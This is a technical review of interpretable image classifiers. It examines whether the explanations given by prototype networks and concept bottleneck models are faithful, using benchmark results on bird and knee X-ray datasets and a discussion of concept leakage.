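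However, the receptive field shows only which pixels can affect a similarity score, not how strongly they do. Pixels in a distant corner may have almost no effect.

Sacha and colleagues built the spatial misalignment benchmark to measure this effect. It alters the photograph outside the highlighted box and checks how much the explanation changes. If the box contains everything that matters, the changes should be close to zero. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* gives formulas for two of the measures:

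location change = 1 − |*b* ∩ *b*′| / |*b* ∪ *b*′|

similarity change = |*s* − *s*′| / *s*

Here *b* is the box and *s* is the prototype's similarity in the original photograph, and *b*′ and *s*′ are their values after the alteration. The location change is 0 if the boxes coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. A third measure is the number of places a prototype moves in the ranking of all prototypes by similarity.

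Janusz and colleagues report results for three earlier networks: ProtoPool, which shares its prototypes between species; TesNet, which is designed to keep its prototypes distinct; and ProtoViT, which uses a transformer as its encoder.

| Network | Location change (%) | Similarity change (%) | Change in rank | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
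| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| ProtoViT | 21.7 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 85.4 | 82.8 |

For ProtoPNet, changing pixels outside the box changed the similarity by nearly a quarter and lowered accuracy by 8 points. The box therefore leaves out pixels that matter, but it isn't arbitrary, since most of the similarity remained. Sacha and colleagues also proposed a remedy that masks everything except the highlighted part and penalises the network during training if the resulting heat map differs from the original.

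### Restricting the receptive field

Carmichael and colleagues took a more direct approach with PixPNet, which compares prototypes with vectors from an earlier layer of the encoder, where receptive fields are smaller. It calculates exactly which pixels can affect each vector and displays that region instead of an enlarged grid cell.

The test comparing the two kinds of heat map began with an image of random pixels and restored the original pixels one at a time, starting with those the heat map rated highest. It measured the share of pixels that had to be restored before the prototype's similarity returned to its original value. This share should be small for a good heat map.

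| Encoder and layer | Average receptive field (% of image) | Accuracy on CUB (%) | Pixels needed, PixPNet's map (%) | Pixels needed, enlarged map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7 | 75.3 | 13.0 | 84.1 |
| VGG-16, fourth pooling layer | 15.7 | 76.4 | 7.0 | 35.5 |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5 | 79.8 | 32.0 | 55.5 |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4 | 80.1 | 43.4 | 92.9 |
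| ResNet-18, second block | 15.4 | 57.2 | 4.1 | 96.8 |

PixPNet's maps did better in every row. The loss in accuracy depends on the comparison. The VGG-13 version scored about 6 points below PixPNet's best version, which reached 81.8%, but the original ProtoPNets reached only 72.7% to 75.7% on full photographs, which PixPNet also used. Accuracy also depends heavily on the encoder, since ResNet-18 scored 19 points below VGG-16 with almost the same receptive field.

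Carmichael and colleagues claim that PixPNet is the only network of its kind that truly localises object parts. The claim cannot apply to the 81.8% version, because its average receptive field is 100% of the image. Even the smallest average receptive field in the table, 9.7%, is fairly large. In a 224 × 224 photograph, it has the area of a square about 70 pixels wide, which could hold a bird's head and some of the water behind it.

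They made two other improvements. PixPNet adds up the ten similarities that belong to each species, so a full explanation contains 10 numbers instead of 4,000 (2,000 similarities and 2,000 weights). They also used a separate validation set of photographs to guide training decisions. The published code for ProtoPNet had used the test set for this, and none of the image-classifying successors they examined had a validation set either. Some accuracies in the earlier literature are therefore probably too high.

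### Encoding each part alone

Choosing an earlier layer doesn't help with a transformer, because every patch can attend to every other patch from the first layer onwards. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested how much prototype and part-based networks rely on information from other patches. They encoded each explained region with all other patches removed and remeasured accuracy. They then retrained the last layers of each network under the same restriction.

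| Network | Accuracy on CUB (%) | Regions in isolation (%) | After retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet with a transformer encoder | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |

The middle column makes the problem look worse than it is, because a network trained on whole photographs has never processed isolated patches and may fail because the input is unfamiliar. The last column is fairer. There, PDiscoFormer recovered most of its accuracy, so its parts contained nearly enough information, but the trained network had also used information from outside them. The other three models did not recover. The choice of regions also matters, since ProtoViT reached 44.8% when Tomczyk and colleagues gave it the larger parts from their own model.

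A simpler test on 200 photographs confirmed the result. It measured how much evidence the network still credited to a region after the region was painted over with the average colour. The ProtoPNet with a transformer encoder retained 83.7% of the evidence. Its explanation could therefore show a bird's head as the reason for its output, and still show nearly the same score after the head was painted over.

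Their own model, IsoPartFormer, is designed to pass these tests. It divides the bird into up to six parts and encodes each one separately. It also encodes each pair of parts together, because some evidence lies in a combination, such as the relation between head and wing. The result is a graph with parts as nodes and pairs as edges. The score of species *c* is

*z*ᶜ = Σₖ *s* *w*ₖ (cos(*f*ₖ, *P*ᶜₖ) − 1) + Σᵤᵥ (*s*′/*E*) (cos(*f*ᵤᵥ, *Q*ᶜᵤᵥ) − 1)

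The vector *f*ₖ represents part *k*, *P*ᶜₖ is the species' prototype for that part, and *w*ₖ is the share of the bird that the part covers. The second sum does the same for pairs, where *E* is the number of pairs. The scales *s* and *s*′ are learned. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, so a perfect match adds 0 and every other match lowers the total.

Suppose the head covers a quarter of the bird, *s* is 20, and the head's cosine is 0.9 with the harbour finch's prototype and 0.7 with the hill finch's. The head then contributes 20 × 0.25 × (−0.1) = −0.5 to the harbour finch's score and −1.5 to the hill finch's. This puts the harbour finch one point ahead on the head, whatever the other parts contribute.

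IsoPartFormer classified 91.9% of CUB birds correctly, compared with 92.6% for the same model with ordinary attention. Across three datasets and two encoder sizes, isolation lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points. Tomczyk and colleagues found that the contribution credited to a part also predicted the effect of removing it from the photograph, with a rank correlation of 0.94, while no competing model they tested exceeded 0.34. When they replaced a part with the same part of another species, the terms of the other parts changed by at most 0.044.

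These are the developers' own results, but are the best evidence so far that a prototype network can give accurate locations without losing much classification accuracy. The separation isn't quite complete, because the weight *w*ₖ depends on the size of the whole bird and the model uses features of the whole photograph to decide where one part ends and the next begins. Isolation also discards the background, which is sometimes useful evidence. On two datasets of everyday objects, PASCAL VOC and STL-10, the best competitor with ordinary attention scored 3.2 and 1.1 points higher.

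The new architecture solves only the problem of location. The score still depends on the cosine between two encoder vectors, so a reader learns that the head mattered but not whether its colour or shape did. The prototypes are also learned vectors. The training photographs in the explanation illustrate them but, unlike the projected patches in ProtoPNet, are not used to calculate the score.

### Fixed and quantised prototypes

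Prototype networks can also suffer from prototype collapse, in which several prototypes come to represent the same feature. Ten prototypes for a species may then look like ten separate reasons for a classification when the network is using only one or two. *OPAL* (2026) prevents the prototype vectors themselves from converging by fixing them before training. Each prototype is one axis of the output space, at right angles to all the others, and each species is represented by a point halfway between its own axes.

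The space has four axes because each of the two invented finches has two prototypes. The harbour finch's point is (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and the hill finch's is (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71). A photograph with the values (0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3) is 0.55 from the first point and 1.20 from the second, so the network outputs "harbour finch". At each position in the grid, the shares of all the prototypes sum to one, which makes two prototypes less likely to respond strongly in the same place.

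This rules out identical prototype vectors, but people may still see no difference between the features. For example, two prototypes could respond to the left and right halves of the same head. *OPAL* also finds its evidence patches by linearly rescaling the grid to the size of the photograph, and calls them the "exact evidence" for the output. Carmichael and colleagues' objection applies to this too, because the vector in a grid cell may depend on a much larger area of the photograph.

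ProtoQuant, built by Janusz and colleagues, addresses prototypes whose scores change when the image is slightly altered. It leaves a pretrained encoder unchanged and uses quantisation, which means it learns a codebook, a limited list of vectors close to the encoder's vectors for training patches. The network compares each patch with every codebook vector and passes the best match for each vector to the label predictor, whose weights cannot be negative.

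On the spatial misalignment benchmark, the version with a transformer encoder had a similarity change of 0.07% and lost only 0.35 points of accuracy. Its location change was still 20.3%, close to ProtoPNet's 24.0%. Janusz and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate methods of drawing the location. They may be right, but that also means users cannot rely on the boxes.

A stable prototype is not necessarily meaningful. ProtoQuant's prototypes matched a single body part about as consistently as ProtoPNet's, with a purity of 0.47 compared with 0.46. PIP-Net scored much higher, at 0.93, but its purity fell to 0.34 when Janusz and colleagues replaced its usual 28 × 28 grid with a 7 × 7 grid and limited how much of the encoder it could retrain. PIP-Net's high purity may therefore depend as much on its finer grid as on its training method.

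ProtoQuant's explanations are also not short by default. It classified 87.8% of CUB birds correctly with the full codebook, but only 67.2% when limited to the ten most heavily weighted prototypes per species. Further training raised the latter figure to 86.1%.

### Comparing networks on equal terms

Most of these results come from researchers testing their own designs, with different encoders and grids. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net using the same encoder, ResNet-50, and the same grid size, 7 × 7. It counts a prototype as active in a photograph if its similarity is more than a tenth of the highest similarity.

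| Network | Accuracy on CUB (%) | Prototypes in total | Active per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2 | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3 | 205 | 168 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0 | 858 | 68 |

ProtoPNet is less complicated than the last column makes it look, because most of its active prototypes have no effect on the prediction for any given species. In both ProtoPNet and PIP-Net, 99.3% of the label predictor's weights were zero, which leaves about 14 prototypes per species.

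A more serious problem for ProtoPNet is that its prototypes for the same species had similar vectors and tended to match the same places. According to the evaluation, the encoder mainly captures general shape and colour rather than separate body parts. PIP-Net's prototypes were much more distinct. Their locations and similarities also shifted least when brightness, colour, noise, blur or compression changed slightly, as expected, since PIP-Net trains on altered copies of each image.

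The evaluation also removed about 108 ProtoPNet prototypes that presumably showed background. Accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%, which the evaluation interprets as a sign that the background had played a significant role. The drop is smaller than the variation between training runs, so this experiment can't show whether the background played such a role.

### Why few people use prototype networks

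Elhadri and colleagues found that research on part-prototype networks grew until 2023 and declined in 2024 and 2025, and that people who want explanations still mostly use post-hoc methods. The practical reasons include slow and unstable training, many settings to tune, and prototypes that differ between training runs. Most of the work concerns photographs of closely related categories, such as bird species or car models. Medical images are often far larger than these networks can process.

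Researchers have also not agreed on how to measure the quality of an explanation. Elhadri and colleagues consider tests with domain experts on real tasks the best method, but such tests are expensive and rare. They list deliberate manipulation as a safety concern, and none of the 53 papers they surveyed offered solutions for safety and practical use.

Some critics' most basic objection to prototype networks is that they are not interpretable in practice, because they learn their prototypes in training without anyone specifying what the prototypes should mean. A user who sees a patch of a bird photo has to guess whether it stands for a hooked bill, a yellow one or the water behind it. These critics suggest, among other things, combining prototypes with the named features of concept bottleneck models, whose designers decide before training what each score should represent.

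## The concept bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues

The idea behind concept bottleneck models (CBMs) predates modern neural networks. Koh and colleagues cite systems from 2009 that recognised faces and animals by first predicting named features. Networks trained directly on the final answer later overtook these systems in accuracy. In 2020 Koh and colleagues revived the idea by resizing one layer of an existing image network to have one number per concept, and adding a loss that pulls each number towards the true value of its concept.

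Koh and colleagues tested their method on two tasks. The first was grading the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays collected by the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI). They used the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity, which ran from 0 to 3 in their version. The ten concepts for this task describe bone spurs, hardened bone and narrowed joint space at different places in the knee. The second task was identifying the species in CUB photographs using 112 yes-or-no concepts.

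### Three ways to train the two parts

In the formula *ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*)), *g* is the concept encoder and *f* is the label predictor. For knees, *f* is a small three-layer network, while for birds it is a single linear layer.

Each training image comes with its true concepts *c* and its true label *y*, so there are two losses. The concept loss *L*c measures how far the scores are from *c*, and the task loss *L*y measures how far the output is from *y*. Koh and colleagues combined them in three ways:

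Independent: *g* minimises *L*c(*g*(*x*), *c*), and *f* minimises *L*y(*f*(*c*), *y*)

Sequential: *g* minimises *L*c(*g*(*x*), *c*), and then *f* minimises *L*y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) while *g* stays fixed

Joint: *g* and *f* together minimise *L*y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ Σⱼ *L*c(*g*ⱼ(*x*), *c*ⱼ)

The number λ sets the weight of each concept's loss in joint training. As λ approaches zero, joint training approaches ordinary training without concepts, and as λ grows large, it approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for the knee task and λ = 0.01 for the bird task. The bird task has 112 concept losses, so their combined weight is about 1.1.

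The three methods give *f* different inputs. In the bird task, *g* produces a *logit* for each concept, an unbounded number that the function σ converts into a probability.

| Training | What *f* receives in training | What *f* receives in use |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concepts, each 0 or 1 | Predicted probabilities |
| Sequential | Logits from a finished *g* | Logits |
| Joint | Logits from a *g* that is still changing | Logits |

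An independently trained *f* learns from true concept labels but then receives *g*'s imperfect predictions. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) also describes this mismatch. A sequentially trained *f* can adapt to *g*'s mistakes. For example, if *g* often confuses grey bills with black ones, *f* can learn to give those scores less weight. In joint training, *g* also adapts to *f*, because the task loss changes both. If a slightly wrong score for "yellow bill" would help *f* name the species, the task loss pushes *g* towards that score, and only the concept loss opposes this.

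### Accuracy on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues compared the three versions with a standard network trained without concepts. For knees, they measured the root mean square error (RMSE), the typical distance between a prediction and the true value. They rescaled each knee concept to a standard deviation of 1, so always guessing the average would give a concept RMSE of about 1.

| Network | Knee grade (RMSE) | Knee concepts (RMSE) | Species wrong (%) | Bird concepts wrong (%) |
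|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0 | 3.4 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3 | 3.4 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9 | 3.1 |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5 | 9.3 |

The standard network has no concept scores, so its concept errors come from a *linear probe*, a simple model trained afterwards to predict the concepts from the network's internal vectors. The probes did clearly worse than the bottleneck models on both datasets. This is a good argument for choosing concepts before training if you want to read them later, since an ordinary network may not represent them in a form that a linear probe can recover.

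The bottleneck did not make predictions of knee X-ray grades less accurate, but it lowered accuracy on bird classification by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Koh and colleagues described the networks as competitive with standard ones, which is fair for the joint version but overstates how well the other two performed.

They also trained a network that predicted the concepts as a side task but did not compute its output from them. It had an RMSE of 0.425 on knees and a species error rate of 16.2% on birds. Most of the improvement on knees therefore probably came from the extra labels rather than the bottleneck, and on birds the labels were more useful without a bottleneck. However, correcting this network's concepts does not change its output.

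All the bird figures may somewhat overstate performance. Caltech, which distributes the dataset, warns that its photographs overlap with ImageNet, on which Koh and colleagues pretrained their bird network. The overlap affects the standard network too, so it matters less for comparing the two models.

The knee model also needed far fewer X-rays. A sequential model trained on about 25% of the data matched the standard network trained on all of it. To explain this, Koh and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which the concepts are a linear function of *d* input numbers, the label is a linear function of *k* concepts, and both contain random noise. With a very large training set, they proved that

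excess error with concepts / excess error without ≤ ((*k*/*d*)σ²y + σ²c) / (σ²y + σ²c),

where excess error means error beyond that of the best possible prediction, and σ²c and σ²y are the variances of the noise in the concepts and the label. Suppose there are a tenth as many concepts as input numbers, σ²c is 1 and σ²y is 9. The ratio is then at most (0.9 + 1)/10 = 0.19. Concepts help most if they are few and less noisy than the label.

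The concept model needed a quarter as many X-rays but 2.75 times as many labels, because each X-ray came with eleven labels instead of one. Koh and colleagues argue that a doctor already looking at an X-ray can add concept labels cheaply, while a new X-ray may be expensive or invasive. There was no such saving in images on CUB, where the standard and joint networks were the most accurate at every training set size.

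### Birds on new backgrounds

Koh and colleagues built a dataset called TravelingBirds to test how much the networks relied on the background. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new scene. In training, every species had its own type of scene, so that all black-billed cuckoos might appear on forest paths. In the test they shuffled the scenes, so that the cuckoos might appear in coffee shops instead.

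The standard network got the species wrong 62.7% of the time, compared with 48.2% for both the joint and independent models and 49.6% for the sequential one. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to several species sharing each concept. Black wings, for example, appear against many backgrounds during training, so no single background predicts them well.

This is a real advantage, but the concept models still misclassified nearly half of the birds. Koh and colleagues called the test a toy experiment and warned that an arbitrary set of concepts would not necessarily make a network more robust.

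### Where the concept labels come from

The concepts in CUB began as 312 attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. The vocabulary came from an online tool for identifying birds, according to *CUB 200 2011*, the technical report on the dataset. Each photograph was labelled by one crowdworker, and crowdworkers disagreed about details such as whether a belly was red or rufous (reddish brown).

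Koh and colleagues reduced this noise with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they recorded black wings for every crow. All photographs of a species therefore have identical concept labels, whatever each one shows. They acknowledged that these labels are wrong for some birds, because parts may be hidden and because males, females and young birds can look different. After the vote, they kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which left 112.

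The vote makes the concept task much easier in one way, because each species has its own list of 112 values and a network that recognises the species can fill in the list. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that such a network could reach 100% concept accuracy without examining a single feature. It would work out the bill colour from the species, which reverses the intended order.

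Saralajew and colleagues compared the majority-vote labels with the crowdworkers' labels for individual photographs, and the two agreed on only about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. Counting only labels that the crowdworkers were sure of raised this to 84%. A network whose outputs matched the crowdworkers' labels exactly would therefore score about 82% on the majority-vote labels, yet the networks of Koh and colleagues scored about 97%. Some of the disagreement comes from crowdworkers' mistakes, which a good network should not reproduce. But Saralajew and colleagues also show photographs in which the majority-vote label describes a leg that is out of sight, so a network cannot get that label from the leg itself.

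They also trained classifiers to name the species from the crowdworkers' labels alone. The best one was right 37.5% of the time. When they trained a joint concept model on these labels instead of the majority-vote ones, species accuracy fell from 72.6% to 58.2%. The 37.5% isn't a strict limit for an image network, which may pick up gradations that a yes-or-no label misses. Still, much of the published accuracy on CUB seems to depend on how Koh and colleagues prepared the labels.

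Another experiment by Saralajew and colleagues suggests what networks learn from such labels. They built a concept model in which each score depends on a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels. They then checked whether the patch with the strongest response lay near the correct part of the bird. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it did.

| Concepts about | Majority-vote labels (%) | Labels for each photograph (%) |
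|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80 | 59 |
| Body | 18 | 46 |
| Wing | 21 | 39 |
| Tail | 1 | 8 |

With majority-vote labels, the model often predicted body or wing colour from the head. A bird's head is a good guide to its species, and the species determines every label. The networks of Koh and colleagues do not confine scores to patches, so the same test does not work on them. But *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* used heat maps on networks of the same kind and found that the score for wing pattern depended on the whole bird.

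The knee labels are better, since radiologists made them for each X-ray. Two radiologists assessed the grade and the joint space, with a procedure for settling some disagreements, and one assessed the other features. Koh and colleagues dropped eight of the 18 features because they were absent from at least 95% of the X-rays. For patients who never reached grade 2 in either knee, the radiologists had assessed only the joint space. Koh and colleagues followed earlier researchers in setting the missing concepts to zero, so most of these patients' concept labels are assumptions based on the grade. Because the concepts could no longer separate the two lowest grades, Koh and colleagues merged them.

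### Correcting a concept

In an intervention, a person compares the concept scores with the image and replaces any that are wrong. The other scores stay the same, and only *f* runs again.

The invented finches can show how this changes an answer. Harbour finches have a yellow bill and a white eye-ring, reed finches have only the yellow bill, and hill finches have neither. Let *b* be the score for the bill and *r* the score for the eye-ring, and suppose *f* has learned these formulas:

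harbour finch = 3*b* + 3*r* − 3

reed finch = 3*b* − 3*r*

hill finch = 3 − 3*b* − 3*r*

The photograph shows a harbour finch with its eye in shadow, and *g* gives 0.93 for the bill and 0.05 for the eye-ring. A birdwatcher brightens the photograph, notices a white ring and changes 0.05 to 1. Softmax turns the species scores into the probabilities in brackets.

| | *b* | *r* | Harbour finch | Reed finch | Hill finch |
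|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.93 | 0.05 | −0.06 (6%) | 2.64 (87%) | 0.06 (7%) |
| After | 0.93 | 1 | 2.79 (95%) | −0.21 (5%) | −2.79 (under 1%) |

The answer changes from reed finch to harbour finch. The birdwatcher did not need to know either species, only what an eye-ring looks like. The change also explains the network's original answer by showing that it would have answered "harbour finch" if it had detected the ring. It does not identify causes outside the network. In Koh and colleagues' example of a swollen knee, correcting a score for swelling could improve the predicted grade even if swelling does not cause arthritis.

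Typing in a 1 works only if *f* expects values between 0 and 1. The sequential and joint bird models expect logits, and a true concept has no natural logit. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of that concept's logits in the training data for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". They admitted that this was ad hoc, but researchers still do it. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses the same percentiles, and it uses joint training because that gave the best results.

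### How much corrections help

In the tests, Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by copying the true concept values from the dataset, so no people took part. They corrected the concepts in a fixed order, starting with those that had helped most on separate validation data. On the knee task, correcting two concepts lowered the RMSE of the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Once all ten were correct, the independent model was the most accurate of the three, although it had been slightly worse than the others without corrections. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, an independently trained *f* had an RMSE of 0.44 with predicted concepts and 0.16 with the true ones, so most of the error on the knee task comes from *g*.

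The independent model benefits most from corrections because its *f* was trained on true concepts, which are what an expert supplies. In the sequential and joint models, *f* was trained on predicted concepts, so true values differ from the inputs it learned from. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with λ at 0.01, which gave the concept loss little weight, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error. They also found that corrections helped less when *f* was linear than when it had three layers, but could not explain why.

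On birds, Koh and colleagues corrected whole groups of concepts at once, since someone who can see a wing's colour can answer all the questions about it. Corrections improved the independent and sequential models substantially, but only after several groups had been corrected. They did not improve the joint model, which was the most accurate of the three without corrections. A joint model that passed probabilities instead of logits to *f* responded better to corrections, but without them its species error rate was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the version that passed logits. A developer choosing between these models therefore has to consider whether someone will be available to make corrections.

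Koh and colleagues chose at random which groups of bird concepts to correct, which wastes most of the expert's time because, with a concept error of about 3%, only three or four of the 112 scores are wrong in a typical photograph. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Shin, Jo and colleagues started with the scores closest to 0.5, where the network was least certain. This halved the species error after 12 corrections, while random selection took 43. They also confirmed that corrections generally work best after independent training.

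When Shin and colleagues corrected every concept on CUB, the error fell to zero. However, the "true" values came from the majority vote, and a full list of them identifies the species, so the simulated expert was in effect supplying the answer. On SkinCon, a dataset of skin diseases, the error was still about 29% with every concept corrected, and the corrections increased the error when training was sequential or joint.

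The vote also causes trouble for unusual birds. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but a few have white ones. Shin and colleagues found that the network identified these few correctly when it wrongly predicted black underparts, but could get the species wrong if someone corrected the colour to white.

Correcting concepts is also a problem when parts of the bird are hidden. Koh and colleagues write in their main text that they corrected a concept only if it was visible, but their appendix describes setting invisible concepts to 0, which means "absent". This can be wrong, since a black tern still has black wings when they are out of view. Shin and colleagues tested the practice on photographs for which every concept prediction was already right, so corrections should have changed nothing. Instead, the species error rose to more than seven times its original level.

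Corrections can help without the majority vote, at least on a small scale. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes a concept model trained on the crowdworkers' original labels for 25 species. Correcting all the concepts raised the model's accuracy, but correcting a few changed little, and the result comes from a single training run. Jointly trained models also don't always improve steadily as more concepts are corrected. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports pronounced dips in accuracy midway through a series of corrections, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* finds that correcting several concepts can increase the error.

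### What the bottleneck guarantees

Because the label predictor of a CBM receives only the concept scores, two different photographs with the same scores get the same output. Anyone can also recompute a species' score from the 112 concept scores and *f*'s weights. Koh and colleagues considered adding a side channel from the image to the output for cases where the named concepts were not enough. They warned that people could no longer cleanly correct a concept, because the side channel might carry the same information.

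This guarantee covers where the output comes from, but not what the scores contain. Koh and colleagues used concept accuracy to show that the scores matched their names, but noted that it can be high for the wrong reasons if the test data share the training data's quirks. Concept accuracy also measures only whether each score is on the right side of 0.5, so the "yellow bill" scores of 0.93 and 0.98 in the earlier leakage example would both count as correct. As logits they are 2.6 and 3.9, a large enough gap for *f* to use, and a reader could not tell from the concept accuracy or the list of scores that it had done so.

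## How concept scores leak information beyond their concepts

Suppose a dataset contains crows and ravens in equal numbers, and every bird in it has black wings. A concept model has a single concept, "black wings", and its encoder gives each crow a score of 0.95 and each raven a score of 0.85. Both scores round to "yes", so the concept accuracy is 100%. The label predictor has learned a very steep function of the score *s*:

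probability of crow = σ(100(*s* − 0.9))

This gives 99.3% for the crows and 0.7% for the ravens, so the network always classifies the birds correctly. But its explanation, that the wings are black, applies equally to both species.

*Mutual information* measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log₂ (*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*)*p*(*b*)))

The sum runs over all pairs of values and is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The true concept is "yes" for every bird, so *p*(*a*, *b*) equals *p*(*a*)*p*(*b*), every logarithm is zero, and the concept carries 0 bits about the species. For the score, only two pairs occur, 0.95 with crow and 0.85 with raven. Each has a probability of ½, while the product of the separate probabilities is ¼, so the sum is 2 × ½ × log₂ 2 = 1 bit.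 This is enough to identify the species exactly, and all of it is leakage. If one bird in ten of each species got the other species' score, the score would still leak 0.53 bits.

Leakage can cause a network to give a wrong answer after someone correctly adjusts a concept score. Suppose a network gives ravens a "black wings" score of 0.85 and crows a score of 1, and uses the difference to tell them apart. If a birdwatcher sees that a raven's wings are black and raises the score to 1, the network changes its answer from "raven" to "crow".

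### Why the training losses allow leakage

When a concept is present, the concept loss for one photograph is −ln *s*. This is 0.05 for the crows and 0.16 for the ravens, or 0.11 on average. An encoder that gave every bird 0.95 would have a concept loss of only 0.05, but the label predictor would have to guess the species, and the task loss would be 0.69. Leaking therefore adds 0.06 to the concept loss and removes nearly 0.69 from the task loss. Joint training minimises the sum of the two losses, so it favours the leak, and more strongly when each bird concept has a weight of only 0.01, as in Koh and colleagues' work.

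Leakage can occur even when the concept loss is low. With scores of 0.999 for crows and 0.99 for ravens, the average concept loss is 0.006, lower than the loss of the encoder that leaked nothing. As logits, these scores are 6.9 and 4.6, which a label predictor can easily separate.

The general reason is that the information a score contains about the photograph *x* has two parts:

*I*(*s*; *x*) = *I*(*s*; *c*) + *I*(*s*; *x* | *c*)

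Part of the information in a concept score is about the true concept *c*. The rest is what the score reveals about the photograph to someone who already knows *c*, and this is the leakage. The concept loss rewards the first part and neither rewards nor penalizes the second. In information theory terms, it makes the score *sufficient* for the concept, meaning that nothing about the concept is missing, but not *minimal*, which would mean that nothing else is included.

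Developers can add a term that penalises the second part. It is hard to compute directly, but it can never exceed the average of

KL(*p*(*s* | *x*) ‖ *q*(*s* | *c*)),

the same divergence that appeared in the attention experiments. Here *p* describes the score for one photograph after the network adds a little random noise, and *q* is a distribution that depends only on the true concept. If both are bell curves with standard deviation *t*, the penalty is (*s*(*x*) − *m*(*c*))² / 2*t*², where *s*(*x*) is the score before the noise and *m*(*c*) is a target shared by all photographs with the same concept value. The penalty pulls crows and ravens towards the same score, and the noise hides any small difference that remains. With a standard deviation of 0.1, scores centred on 0.95 and 0.85 would overlap so much that even the best label predictor would be right only 69% of the time. If the penalty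 removed the difference completely, the network would have to guess, which is the correct result for a network that knows only that the wings are black.

### One concept doing the work of ten

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues exposed leakage by training the knee X-ray models of Koh and colleagues with one of the ten concepts at a time and comparing them with a label predictor that received the true value of that concept. The table gives the error of the predicted grade (RMSE) for three concepts and for all ten together.

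| Model | Concept 1 only | Concept 7 only | Concept 10 only | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model predicted the grade almost as well from concept 10 alone as from all ten concepts, although the true value of concept 10 predicts the grade poorly. The encoder had evidently stored much of the information about the grade in a score labelled as one feature of the knee.

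The other two models stayed much closer to the true values, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only way to get the intended benefits of concept models. But even these two models sometimes had a lower error than the true concept allowed. For concept 1, their errors were 0.56 and 0.58, against 0.62 for the true concept. The gaps are small, but larger than the variation between training runs. The independent model uses the same label predictor as the bottom row, so its predicted score must have contained useful information that the true value did not.

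One study of bird classification compared how much each concept mattered to a model's output with how much it mattered to a label predictor that received true concepts. The R² was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Someone using the joint model to learn which features distinguish the species would therefore often be misled.

### Leakage without joint training

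In sequential training, the encoder learns the concepts before the label predictor is trained, so its training doesn't reward storing information about the label. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that the encoder's concept scores can still leak this information.

One experiment used a network trained to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even from two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". All 4s and 5s were then removed from the data. The true concepts were now "no" for every image and carried no information about the answer, so a label predictor given them could only guess, with 50% accuracy. When it was given the encoder's probabilities for the two concepts instead, its accuracy was 69%.

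Mahinpei and colleagues attribute this to how an encoder computes a probability. The probability of "4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so it also contains information about where the image lies relative to the others. They summarised the images by their first principal component, the single direction in which they vary most. This component had a correlation of −0.72 with the "4" score and −0.67 with the "5" score, and it alone could predict odd or even with 86% accuracy. Random concepts, defined by arbitrary planes through the space of images, also leaked, and adding more of them increased the leakage. The amount also depended on the architecture and training settings, so 69% is not a typical figure.

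Leakage can mislead anyone who uses a concept model to learn about the world. In the paper's example, a network predicts Parkinson's disease from a score for "increased tremors". If the score predicts the disease well, a researcher might conclude that tremors are strongly related to Parkinson's in the data, but the prediction may depend on other information in the score.

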